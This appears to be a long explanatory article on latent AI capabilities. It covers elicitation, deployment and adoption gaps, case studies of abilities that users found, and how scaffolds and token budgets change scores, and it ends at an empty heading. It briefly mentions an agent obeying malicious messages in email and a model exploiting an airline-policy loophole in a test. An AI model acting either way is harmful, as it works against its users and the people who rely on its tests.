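# Latent AI capabilities that developers leave untested or unused

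## What is a latent capability?

A latent capability is something that a trained AI model can do under conditions that take little effort or money to set up, but that nobody has yet demonstrated or used. Most of the discussion concerns large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which take in text and produce more text. Developers train such a model on an enormous body of text, and its abilities come from that training rather than being programmed one by one. Bowman (2023), a researcher at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, writes that experts cannot yet interpret the inner workings of these models. People therefore find out what a model can do by giving it tasks, and the results depend a good deal on how they present the tasks. Bowman adds that brief interactions with a language model are often misleading.

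### The model and the system around it

Strictly speaking, a model is a very large file of numbers that stay fixed once training ends, together with the code that runs them. Given some text, it produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Users and testers interact with a system, which consists of the model, the developer's standing instructions, any outside software the model can call, filters that block certain answers, and limits on length. GPT-4 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI has run on many different models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "general-purpose AI" for both models and systems. That suits a report about risk, but a claim about what "the AI" can do is unclear unless the reader knows whether it refers to the model or the system.

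Training comes in stages. A first, very large run on general text gives the model its knowledge and command of language. Post-training is everything after that, including training to follow instructions and use tools. Fine-tuning further trains a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples, and outsiders can do it if they have access to the model's numerical weights. According to the International AI Safety Report, as quoted in the legal blog post *AI Safety* (2026), improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

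Tool use means that a model calls outside software, such as a code interpreter, a browser or a search engine. The model cannot run the software itself, so it writes a request in an agreed format. A surrounding program, called a scaffold or harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. If the scaffold repeats this cycle many times, so that the model can read a result, try something else and work towards a goal, the model, scaffold and tools together make up an agent. A poor score on a test of an agent may come from either the model or the harness, because the test measures both working together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

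The last piece is the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write on one task. Many recent models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, so the budget limits how much reasoning they can do. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reports an arithmetic experiment in which answers averaged 7,391 tokens for multiplication in base 7 (a number system with only the digits 0 to 6) and 2,702 tokens for ordinary addition. A limit of 5,000 tokens would have been enough for the typical addition but would have cut off the typical base-7 multiplication, and a tester might have recorded that as a failure of arithmetic.

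### Three testers and one multiplication

The result of a capability test can depend heavily on its set-up. In a hypothetical example, three people test the same model on the same kind of problem, multiplying two twelve-digit numbers.

Ana asks the model to multiply the two numbers in a chat window with no tools. The school method takes 144 single-digit multiplications and a long chain of carries, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. The model replies immediately with a number that starts correctly but has errors in later digits.

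Ben gives the model a code interpreter. The model writes one line of code, the interpreter runs it, and the right answer comes back.

Carla builds a scaffold that gives the model a hundred such problems. For each one, the scaffold runs the model's code and checks the answer by dividing it by one of the two numbers. If the result isn't the other number, the scaffold sends the problem back to the model. All hundred final answers are right.

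Ana can conclude only that this model, with this prompt and no tools, got this multiplication wrong on this attempt. She has not asked it to write out the steps or let it try again, so she cannot conclude that it is unable to multiply twelve-digit numbers, even unaided. She has even less reason to conclude that an application built on the model will fail at arithmetic.

Ben knows more from his one attempt than Ana does from hers. The model could not have guessed a 23- or 24-digit number by luck, so it can turn the problem into working code. Ben's attempt doesn't show whether the model can do the sum without the interpreter, or how often it would succeed on repeated attempts.

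Carla has evidence of reliability. Even after a hundred correct answers out of a hundred, the true failure rate could be up to about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence, but that is good enough for most purposes. However, her result measures the whole system. If the scaffold sent thirty problems back for a second try, the model alone is much less reliable than the system, and Carla has to check the logs to find out whether that happened. She should also make sure that the scaffold isn't solving the problems itself, since a program that can check a product by exact division could also have computed it.

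Many tests of real models have produced results like Ana's. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists arithmetic with large numbers, especially multiplication, among the tasks that language models quickly fail. Models have had more trouble with the last digit of an answer than with the first, although a person can find the last digit of a product just by multiplying the final digits of the two numbers. Research summarised in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that accuracy falls as the numbers get longer and require more carries. Much of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024 studies of models that developers have since replaced. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and a large Llama model failed even at four-digit by four-digit products, and adds in a footnote that newer commercial models which succeed may be relying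 on tools. An outsider who sees only the correct answer often cannot tell whether it came from Ana's set-up or Ben's.

### What a failed test proves

A model can do a task if it succeeds in at least one affordable set-up. One success is therefore enough to show that it can, while a failure rules out only the set-up tested. Ten ways of wording the request, four sets of tools and five token budgets make 200 combinations, so a developer who has tried one has left 199 untested.

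People who experimented with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI opened to selected users in the summer of 2020, found almost immediately that a failed attempt does not prove the model lacks an ability. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who tested the model at length that summer, wrote the best-known statement of this: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." ("Sampling" here means having the model generate text.) *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a discussion thread on the website MetaFilter, includes the line in a post of 18 July 2020, along with Branwen's reason for it. In the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had failed him, he had later found a prompt and settings that worked. The blog post *GPT-3* (2020), from the same month, also says that a failure proves only that the prompt did not work. It tested only four slightly different prompts for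 the opening of a story, with five runs of each, but the rule follows from the meaning of "can" and does not depend on that test.

The rule is easy to overstate, because repeated failures are evidence of a low success rate. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on any one attempt, the chance that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 14%, the chance of failing once is 86%, ten times in a row 22%, and 32 times in a row less than 1%. A tester who has watched 32 failures therefore has good reason to think that *p* is well under 14% in that set-up. If the prompt cut off half the question, however, all 32 failures came from the same mistake and are not evidence about how the model would do with any other prompt.

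The 14% figure was measured in the base-7 experiment. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* reports that a mid-sized model, R1-14B, got 14% of the multiplications in one setting right on the first attempt, but solved 84% of them at least once within 32 attempts. If the model had a 14% chance on every problem, it would have solved about 99% of them within 32 attempts, so the problems must have differed a good deal in how hard they were for it. A smaller model, R1-1.5B, solved none in 32 attempts in a slightly different setting. With one attempt per problem, both models look similarly poor, and the difference appears only with repeated attempts. The smaller model was also tested without tools, and it might do perfectly well with a code interpreter.

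A spurious failure is a failed test run caused by something easily fixed, such as a bug, a refusal or a badly formatted prompt, rather than by a lack of ability. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a collection of computing tasks. An agent can write a good script and still fail if the task doesn't say where to save it and the automatic check looks in only one folder. In Anthropic's experience, a score of zero over many attempts by the strongest models is most often a sign of a broken task. Another test failed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for finding a loophole in an airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen.

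Successes need checking as well. The model may have seen the answer in training, the marking may be faulty, or the model may have guessed, which works one time in four on a question with four options. A genuine success shows that the model has the ability, but not that it is dependable. Anthropic distinguishes two measures: pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, and pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. For an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, three attempts give a pass@k of 98% and a pass^k of 42%. Pass^k matters to a company that sells an automatic booking service, while pass@k matters to someone who is trying to break into a computer and can see when an attempt has worked.

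The definition of a latent capability also contains the words "cost little", which are essential. Without such a limit, almost any ability would count as latent in almost any model, since enough new training could put it there. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* illustrates this difficulty. Standard fine-tuning did not produce a network that could multiply, but a different training method did. The successful network had acquired an internal mechanism for keeping track of distant digits, which the other network lacked. It would be odd to call multiplication a latent capability of the network without the mechanism. Fine-tuning can draw out an existing ability or teach a new one, and there is no agreed amount of work that separates the two. Anyone who describes a capability as latent should therefore state what work it took to reveal it.

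### Three gaps

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompting, tools, scaffolding, more computing time or fine-tuning. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance measured in a test and the performance that reasonable further elicitation would reach. If Ana's employer tests the model without tools on a hundred products and reports two correct, while Carla's set-up gets all hundred, the gap on that test is 98 percentage points. In practice, testers only ever see part of the gap, because the upper figure is the best result anyone has achieved so far and someone may later do better.

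The *deployment gap* is the difference between what a developer knows its model can do and what its products let users do. Suppose the developer has seen Carla's results and still sells a chat service with no code interpreter, because running code for millions of people is expensive or because users could abuse it. The developer knows about the capability and has chosen, perhaps rightly, not to offer it.

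The *adoption gap* is the difference between what products allow and what users do with them. For example, most customers still type sums into the chat box and copy out wrong answers, even though the product includes a code interpreter at no extra charge.

As one of these gaps shrinks, another opens. When a tester discovers an ability, the elicitation gap shrinks and a deployment gap opens. When the developer ships the ability in a product, the deployment gap closes and an adoption gap opens, because nobody has used the feature yet. A statement that "the gap" is growing or shrinking therefore means little unless readers know which gap it refers to.

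### "Capability overhang"

On 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter that the field had a "Capability Overhang problem" (Clark, 2022, *Import AI 310*). He was commenting on researcher Jason Wei's list of 137 emergent abilities, which are nearly absent in small models and appear rather suddenly in larger ones. The abilities ranged from arithmetic to Swahili proverbs. People knew about them only because somebody had built a test for each, and Clark asked about the ones that nobody had thought to test for. "Today's models are far more capable than we think", he wrote, and he called the techniques for exploring them "very juvenile". The elicitation gap is widest for these untested abilities because no test for them exists. Clark's argument is an extrapolation. The 137 discoveries make further ones likely, but we can't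 infer from them how many remain or whether they matter.

Clark was still using "capability overhang" in the same sense three years later. In *Import AI 438*, from December 2025, he applied it to computer security, after researchers had shown that a purpose-built scaffold got much more out of existing models than several general-purpose scaffolds did. The opening essay of the same issue describes a different problem, the adoption gap, which he did not call an overhang there. He wrote that most people encounter AI as mediocre generated content or as a source of cooking tips, and that finding out what the systems can do takes free time and curiosity.

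OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a policy paper addressed to governments, defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how a typical person uses them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment*, dated 18 January 2026, compares what AI systems can do with "the value most people, businesses, and countries are actually capturing". Use and value can differ, since a firm may use a tool all day and gain little from it, but both definitions locate the shortfall among users.

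The phrase now has two meanings. In Clark's sense, nobody knows what the models can do, and the remedy is better testing. OpenAI uses the phrase for abilities that are broadly known but underused, and recommends wider access, training and more ambitious use. It has a commercial interest in that remedy because it sells subscriptions. Evidence for one sense does not support the other. OpenAI bases its claim on a comparison of heavy ChatGPT users with typical ones, and concedes in a footnote that this does not measure the most the tools can do. In OpenAI's sense, "the capability overhang is growing" describes how customers use the models, and does not mean that models hold more and more undiscovered abilities.

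### Why the gaps matter

Developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly by testing it, and they describe many of those tests in a system card, a report released with the model that covers its tests, risks and safeguards. If the testers worked the way Ana did, the card will understate what the model can do, and the safeguards may be too weak for people who later work the way Carla did. Governments face the same problem indirectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A large elicitation gap makes the dilemma worse, because a finding of "no dangerous ability" may reflect a weak test, and readers usually cannot tell whether it does.

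Latent capabilities make AI progress harder to forecast because a jump in a standard test score may come from a better model or from a better scaffold around the old one. Researchers sometimes compare the two using compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a developer would need to match the improvement from an enhancement. A scaffold with a gain of five raises the score as much as using five times the training compute would. Forecasters who ignore such enhancements will be surprised by progress that arrives without a new model, and they may also credit new models with gains that were available all along.

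It is unclear whether the elicitation gap is growing or shrinking. A commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that it has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4. He argues that developers now train models heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, and that this already elicits much of the capability that is easy to reach. He allows that models may still be under-elicited on messier work, where nobody can readily check the result. The argument is sensible, but it is one person's guess, and it applies best to the kinds of task on which developers train.

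Users have the most obvious stake in this. Someone who tried a chatbot once, got a wrong answer to a multiplication and gave up has drawn the conclusion that Ana isn't entitled to draw, and may be doing by hand what the software could do in a second. Users can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a chat window alone will do as well as Carla's system. A customer who has seen that system's hundred correct answers should find out whether the version on sale includes the interpreter and the checker.

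## Which capabilities did outside users find first?

Outside users have several times got an AI model to do something that its developer had reported it couldn't do, or had never mentioned. The best-documented case dates from July 2020, when players of a text adventure game got OpenAI's GPT-3 to solve kinds of arithmetic problem that it had failed in OpenAI's own tests. Later cases, involving chess, personal assistants and 3D animation, are harder to interpret. The developer may not have known about the ability, or may have known but not published it. It may also have said openly that its models could do such things but not built a product around them, which is a deployment gap. Outsiders rarely see a company's internal test records, so they usually have to infer which explanation is right.

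### Arithmetic in a fantasy game, 2020

In Latitude's game AI Dungeon, the player types what a character does and a language model writes what happens next. In the summer of 2020, the game's "Dragon" mode ran on a version of GPT-3. Most people had no direct access to GPT-3, so the game was the easiest way for them to try it.

OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3 in May 2020 reported poor results on simple arithmetic such as multiplication, and early users saw the same failures. According to *NN Inner Monologue* (Branwen, 2021), users then found that the model could solve such problems if they wrote a scene in which a character worked through the calculation one step at a time. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a list of early examples and later research, includes two Twitter posts from 17 July 2020 and posts from 4chan's video-games board, where one player put the questions to Holo, an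 anime character.

The players had changed only the text before the answer. GPT-3 had no working memory apart from the words already on the page, so it could not carry out a long calculation before writing the first digit of the result. It also imitated ordinary writing, in which people seldom show their working, so it tended to guess at once. In Branwen's simple model of why writing out the steps helps, a problem with *n* steps comes out right with probability *P*ⁿ, where *P* is the chance of getting each step right. Smaller, more explicit steps are easier to get right, which raises *P*. With five steps, increasing *P* from 90% to 99% takes the chance of a correct answer from 59% to 95%. Branwen guesses that getting the same improvement from a bigger model with the naive prompt might take more than ten times the scale.

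Latitude found something similar on a test that OpenAI had used. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "carry" in "you must carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". In OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 did no better than chance. In *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities*, Latitude (2021) reports that one of its researchers had raised the score above chance the summer before by changing the prompt. A normal prompt shows the model a few examples, each with an input and an output. The researcher added a line headed "reason" between the two, so GPT-3 wrote its own reason before answering. The post gives no figure, but the title of a 2020 entry in the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* gives 69% on Word in Context, where guessing would get about half.

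The Word in Context result is stronger evidence than the arithmetic, because OpenAI had tested for this ability and published a negative finding. OpenAI had good reason to report the better score for its new model, so it very probably did not know that a better prompt existed.

Outsiders discovered the technique about two months after the paper came out. Academic papers on it came later. The directory lists Nye and colleagues' paper on "scratchpads" under 2021 and Wei and colleagues' paper on "chain-of-thought prompting", which gave the technique its usual name, under 2022, at least 17 months after the players' posts. Developers then built the technique into their models. Branwen writes that training on written-out reasoning had become standard by 2023, and in 2025 OpenAI advertised GPT-5 as having "thinking built in".

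In an April 2026 article, Reisner, a staff writer at *The Atlantic*, argues that the AI industry is copying a trick that gamers on 4chan invented. This gives the gamers too much credit, since the directory also lists a 2017 paper by Ling and colleagues on programs that learn to solve algebra problems and explain the solutions. Researchers were already working on written-out reasoning, and the gamers discovered that GPT-3 could do it without further training.

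### The uses of ChatGPT, 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In a January 2026 statement, the company recalled being "shocked by how quickly it was adopted" and by the creative uses people found for it. *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article by the European think tank CFG, notes that ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a developer has to release a model to a million people before discovering some of the things it can do.

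Unlike Amodei's remark, OpenAI's statement is about uses rather than abilities. Someone who has ChatGPT draft a wedding speech has found a new use for a writing ability that OpenAI knew about. The statement doesn't name any ability that OpenAI's staff had missed, so it is weak evidence of an elicitation gap and better evidence that the company had misjudged what people would want.

CFG gives two examples of surprises after release. When two researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat "TheNitromeFan", it replied with the number 128, and when they tried "SolidGoldMagikarp", it defined the word "distribute". OpenAI's engineers probably wouldn't have thought to test those words, but the answers are malfunctions, so a count of latent capabilities should leave them out.

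### Chess, 2023

On 18 September 2023 the programmer Slatton (2023) announced that a new OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, could play chess at about 1800 Elo. Elo is a rating of chess strength, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% against them. The model readily beat the chess program Stockfish at a level that Slatton put at 1700, lost respectably to it at 2000, and never attempted an illegal move. Another user reported reproducing the result within four hours. Carlini, a computer scientist, connected the model to the chess website Lichess so that anyone with an account could play against it. The model beat Carlini, a casual player, and lost to one of his coworkers.

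Slatton had earlier reported that GPT could not play chess. He had tried to build a chess bot on GPT-4, giving it long instructions and a description of the board and letting it reason step by step. He expected it to reach about 1000 Elo, but it lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead. He concluded from the new result that the problem lay with the chat models, which developers train further on human feedback so that they converse well. The new model continued whatever text it received, which suits a list of chess moves.

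His explanation may be right, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The players of AI Dungeon had changed a prompt, while Slatton had changed the model, and the two models differed in more than their chat training. *Rauno's Shortform*, a set of short forum posts, cites tests in which the gap between chat models and others was much smaller outside OpenAI's GPT family. If chat training generally destroyed chess ability, a similar gap should have appeared there. It also cites an evaluation in which GPT-4 lost many of its games to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by proposing illegal moves. Such losses are weak evidence of how well GPT-4 chooses among legal moves. The ordinary GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT reached a rating of 1402 over 19 games when a player gave it the full list of moves on every turn.

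Better prompts could recover some of the missing skill. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about language models, describes experiments in which including three examples of valid moves in the prompt greatly improved play. Having the model write out all the previous moves before choosing the next one also helped. Writing out the moves may help for the same reason as writing out arithmetic, since it puts the state of the game into text that the model can use.

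OpenAI probably knew or suspected that its models could play chess but had not said so. In December 2023, three months after Slatton's post, the company disclosed in a research paper that GPT-4's training data included chess games in standard notation. According to the passage that Willison quotes, it included only games by players rated 1800 or higher. A company that selects games by the strength of the players presumably expects its model to learn some chess, but whether OpenAI had also measured the result is unknown. The disclosure concerned GPT-4, so it is only a guess that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had learned from a similar collection. It is also unclear why GPT-4, which had certainly trained on strong games, played so badly for Slatton. OpenAI may not have known how much the set-up mattered.

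### OpenClaw, 2025–2026

OpenClaw is a free agent that runs on existing language models. People install it on their own computers and instruct it through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Discord. Binns (2026) describes it as the "weekend project" of a single developer, Peter Steinberger, who released it in November 2025. According to *Agents Unleashed*, it manages calendars, summarises emails and sends reminders.

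Peter Steinberger built the first version of OpenClaw in only one hour, according to *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026). The profile calls what he built "the model", but it was a scaffold that connected a model trained by an AI company to a user's messages and software. One hour of one person's work is little enough for the ability to count as latent, but the program that became famous took much more. Willison (2026) notes that its first commit (a saved change to the code) dates from 25 November 2025, and that less than three months later it had 10,000 commits from 600 contributors. Much of what OpenClaw could do by February may have depended on that later work.

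AI companies already knew that their models could call software and work through a task in many steps. Anthropic, for example, was selling Claude Code, an agent for programmers. Steinberger offered this ability as a general assistant that people could message from their phones, so this is mainly a case of a known ability that the large developers had not released in that form. They may have hesitated over security, because an agent with access to someone's email can do real damage if it makes a mistake or obeys a malicious message. The founder of AI.com, which announced its own version of OpenClaw in February 2026, thought security would attract customers and said his company was "hardening" it. Willison thought the product looked like vaporware, since visitors could only reserve a name.

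The delay is hard to measure here because no single model release made OpenClaw possible. The developers responded quickly. Anthropic forced Steinberger to drop the earlier name Clawdbot, Schmelzer reports in *Peter Steinberger rebrands his AI agent project to OpenClaw*. On 14 February 2026, 81 days after the first commit, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that an open-source foundation would take over the project, according to the encyclopaedia article *OpenClaw*.

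By then OpenClaw had 196,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Stars work much like bookmarks, so they measure interest, not how often the agent finishes a task correctly. Binns says OpenClaw spread at remarkable speed "despite its technical limitations".

### Blender, 2026

In September 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, gave OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra a copy of his forthcoming book and asked for a trailer from an AI's point of view. The model wrote a script, built an animated scene in Blender, a 3D modelling program, and worked out how to generate voices, music and sound effects. It delivered a film after 45 minutes. Mollick had not told it to use Blender, and he writes that he did not know it could until it did.

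Mollick then asked for an action-film version. The model made a second animation in Blender, used it as a storyboard, operated a video generator through his browser and edited the results together. Mollick gave minor creative feedback but made none of the production decisions. He admits the films have plenty of flaws.

Mollick tests AI systems constantly, so if he didn't know about this ability, most customers probably didn't either. This doesn't show whether OpenAI knew, since it may have tested the model with Blender many times or never. Blender accepts commands written in Python, so anyone who knew that the model could write code and operate software might have predicted that it could use Blender. OpenAI had released the ability, whether or not anyone there knew that it worked with Blender, because a paying customer could use it from his own account.

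Mollick presents the films as examples of a "capability overhang". Like OpenAI, he uses the term to mean an adoption gap. He attributes part of his success to his own knowledge. He chose the projects, could see where the model had gone wrong and knew when to ask for another version. Someone without that knowledge might well have made a worse film with the same subscription.

### What anecdotes can prove

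A few successes are a poor basis for estimating how many abilities developers miss, mainly because people publish their successes and forget their failures. The experiments with GPT-3 show how much failure can go unreported. In *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, Robertson (2020) used AI Dungeon to get the model to add up a list of numbers by recursion, repeatedly taking one number off the list and adding it to a running total. Robertson had to run two sessions, coach the model through mistakes and twice ask it to try again, and the model still struggled with large additions.

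Robertson thought any patient person with an hour to spare could reproduce the result. But a reader who pasted in the opening question got a muddled answer and could not see how to continue. Robertson suggested that the reader had given up too quickly, but admitted to having nearly quit several times. If Robertson had quit, there would be no post, and nobody would count the attempt as evidence against GPT-3. Another commenter expected the most widely shared examples to be those where it was hardest to see how much of the work the human had done. Slatton was unusual in publishing his failure with GPT-4, which makes his later success more informative.

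The number of users also makes outside discoveries likely even when a developer tests carefully. Suppose one user in 100,000 would try the prompt that reveals some ability. A team of 50 testers, each as likely as an ordinary user to try it, has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding the ability. If each tester is 100 times as likely to try it, the team's chance is still only about 5%. Among a million users, at least one will almost certainly find it. An outside discovery therefore isn't by itself evidence of careless testing. The GPT-3 paper is more open to criticism, since a small change to the prompt's format overturned a result that OpenAI had published.

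Any collection of outside discoveries is also one-sided because it leaves out the abilities that developers found first. A developer that finds an ability before release can announce it as a feature, and no one later tells a story about its discovery. Five striking cases in six years could mean that developers miss many abilities, or that they miss only a few and those become famous. Finding out which is true would require counting the abilities that developers found first as well, and much of that information is in company records.

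The cases also differ in what stayed fixed. In the Word in Context test, the task and model family stayed the same, and the main change was the "reason" line. Slatton compared different models, and OpenClaw added new software and hundreds of contributors. Researchers can avoid much of this confusion by running the same model on the same tasks with different scaffolds, as they did with the computer-security scaffold ARTEMIS, and by reporting failures along with successes.

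## How much more can a model do with tools, scaffolds and larger budgets?

Changing a model's tools, scaffold or token budget can multiply its score several times or have no effect. The gain depends on the task, the model's training and how poor the original set-up was. Some of the largest recorded gains come from models from 2020 to 2023, which had little training in using tools or reasoning step by step. Recent models often score about the same with different competent coding scaffolds. But a scaffold that discards a model's earlier reasoning can lower its score by more than a third, and a small token budget can hide its ability to do long tasks.

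### Gains in units of training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten extra points on a quiz may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted the benefits of tools, prompts and scaffolds into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). The calculation has four steps:

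1. Measure the score *p* of a model whose training took an amount of computation *C*.
2. Add the enhancement, such as a calculator or a better prompt, and measure the new score *q*.
3. Estimate *C*′, the training computation that a model without the enhancement would need to reach *q*.
4. Divide: CEG = *C*′/*C*.

Toolformer is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) that its developers fine-tuned to call a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar. Training the underlying model took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, compared with about 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. With its tools, Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. A model without tools would presumably need more training computation than GPT-3 to match Toolformer,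 so *C*′ is above 3.1 × 10²³ and the gain is more than 20.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that the fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. It ran for 2,000 steps, each on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 262 million tokens in total. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to roughly 10¹⁹ operations.

On other tests the same tools helped less. In question answering, Toolformer beat OPT, a 66-billion-parameter model, for a gain of more than 7. In translation it showed no significant improvement, even though it could call a translation system, so the gain was 1. Toolformer and GPT-3 also come from different families and learned from different data, so some of the factor of 20 may have nothing to do with tools.

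The table gives a selection of the gains and costs that Davidson and colleagues calculated.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of each answer (multiple of the original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | 1 to more than 20 | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | about 2 to more than 26 | none | 5 to 50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | more than 9 on several tests | none | 10 |
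| Agent that searches through possible actions (LATS) | more than 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 |
| Second model that picks the best of 100 answers | more than 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Training on human demonstrations and ratings (InstructGPT) | none on many tests, more than 3,900 at following instructions | about 0.3% | 1 |

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5. A chat service with millions of users could not afford to pay 200 times as much for each answer, but someone who needs one hard problem solved easily could. An enhancement can therefore matter for safety even if it is too expensive to sell.

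Davidson and colleagues took their figures from the papers that introduced the enhancements and ran no experiments themselves. The researchers who wrote those papers had a strong incentive to choose tests that favored their methods. Davidson and colleagues warn that they have little confidence in any single estimate and that many of the gains are narrow. For example, learning to use a calculator helps a model with arithmetic and little else, whereas more training compute tends to help with most things.

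Very large gains need particular caution because they may mostly reflect how little extra training helps on a test. If ten times the training compute adds only one point, an enhancement that adds three points has a gain of 10³, or 1,000. On a test where ten times the compute adds ten points, a three-point improvement has a gain of only 10^0.3, or about 2. For one mathematics model, this kind of extrapolation gave a gain of 1,200,000, and Davidson and colleagues themselves call some of their estimates implausibly high. The method also does not work for agents that browse the web or run experiments, because a bare model cannot do those tasks at all, however much training compute it gets.

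### What remained after post-training

If a developer has already trained its model to follow instructions and use tools, outsiders may have less untapped capability left to find. In 2024 METR, which tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, tried to measure how much less. It collected 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, repairs to faulty servers, estimation problems and questions that required web searches. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point the agents' scores had levelled off.

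METR tested a version of GPT-4 that had only been pretrained on general text. In a simple scaffold that could run code, it completed 5±2% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which had also been through OpenAI's post-training, completed 30±6% in the same scaffold. METR then improved the prompts, added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. With these changes, the score was 38±6%, but the increase from 30% was not statistically significant.

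OpenAI's post-training improved performance on these tasks about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did, and METR's own work improved it much less. METR took this as tentative evidence that outsiders can't easily make a model far more capable once its developer has trained it competently as an agent. But a poor choice of scaffold can easily make a model perform worse. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model.

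METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the version without post-training, so 5% is probably too low and the measured gain from post-training is probably too large. The 8-point gain may be an underestimate, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service and left many obvious techniques untried. METR expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

Both studies are dated because they concern GPT-3, GPT-4 and their contemporaries. Developers have since made step-by-step reasoning and tool use part of ordinary post-training, so asking a 2026 model to think step by step is unlikely to produce another ninefold gain. METR's experiment better explains why, since most of the improvement it measured came from the developer's own training.

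### Coding scaffolds

Much of the recent evidence on scaffolds comes from programming. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix 500 faults from real open-source software, and automatic tests check each fix. *Why benchmarking is hard*, a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that changing only the scaffold shifts scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. Elsewhere, Epoch AI writes that performance on this test depends as much on the scaffold as on the model's raw capabilities.

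According to the change log in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a February 2026 upgrade of the scaffold, software environments and token limits led to significantly better scores. Because all three changed together, the improvement can't be credited to the scaffold alone. It does mean that the earlier scores were too low, and that anyone comparing an old model's score from before the upgrade with a new model's score from after it would have mistaken some of the upgrade's effect for progress in AI.

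METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found much smaller differences. Anthropic and OpenAI have put a great deal of work into Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents they respectively sell. Sceptics had suggested that METR was underrating models by testing them in its own two scaffolds, which are more general. The simpler one, ReAct, repeatedly lets the model act and shows it the result. Triframe has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before one is carried out.

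METR compared the scaffolds by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. To see whether a difference could be due to chance, it resampled its data many times and recalculated the horizon each time. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longer horizon with Claude Code in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 had a longer horizon with Codex than with Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also quadrupled the token budget for Claude Code, from 8 million to 32 million, but this barely changed the horizon.

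The commercial agents are designed to work with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more "if you want", when nobody was reading. METR also ran the agents through rough wrappers, and thought that prompts encouraging the agents not to give up early might have produced moderately better results. The experiment shows that two expensive products gave these models no large advantage on long tasks without human help, but it didn't test how useful the products are to a programmer who checks in every few minutes.

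Epoch AI's figures are the largest differences it found, so they presumably include some poor scaffolds, while METR compared good ones. The choice between good scaffolds may matter more for cost than for success rates. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 computing tasks. Each model's success rate differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, but the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that switching from a general scaffold to a specialist one can in some cases give the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price.

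When a tester limits how many tokens a model can use, the model's measured ability depends on how many tokens its scaffold needs. If a model can solve a task using 100,000 tokens with one scaffold but needs 4 million with another, a test with a limit of one million will record a success with the first and a failure with the second, even though the model can do the task with both.

### ARTEMIS and the agents that scored zero

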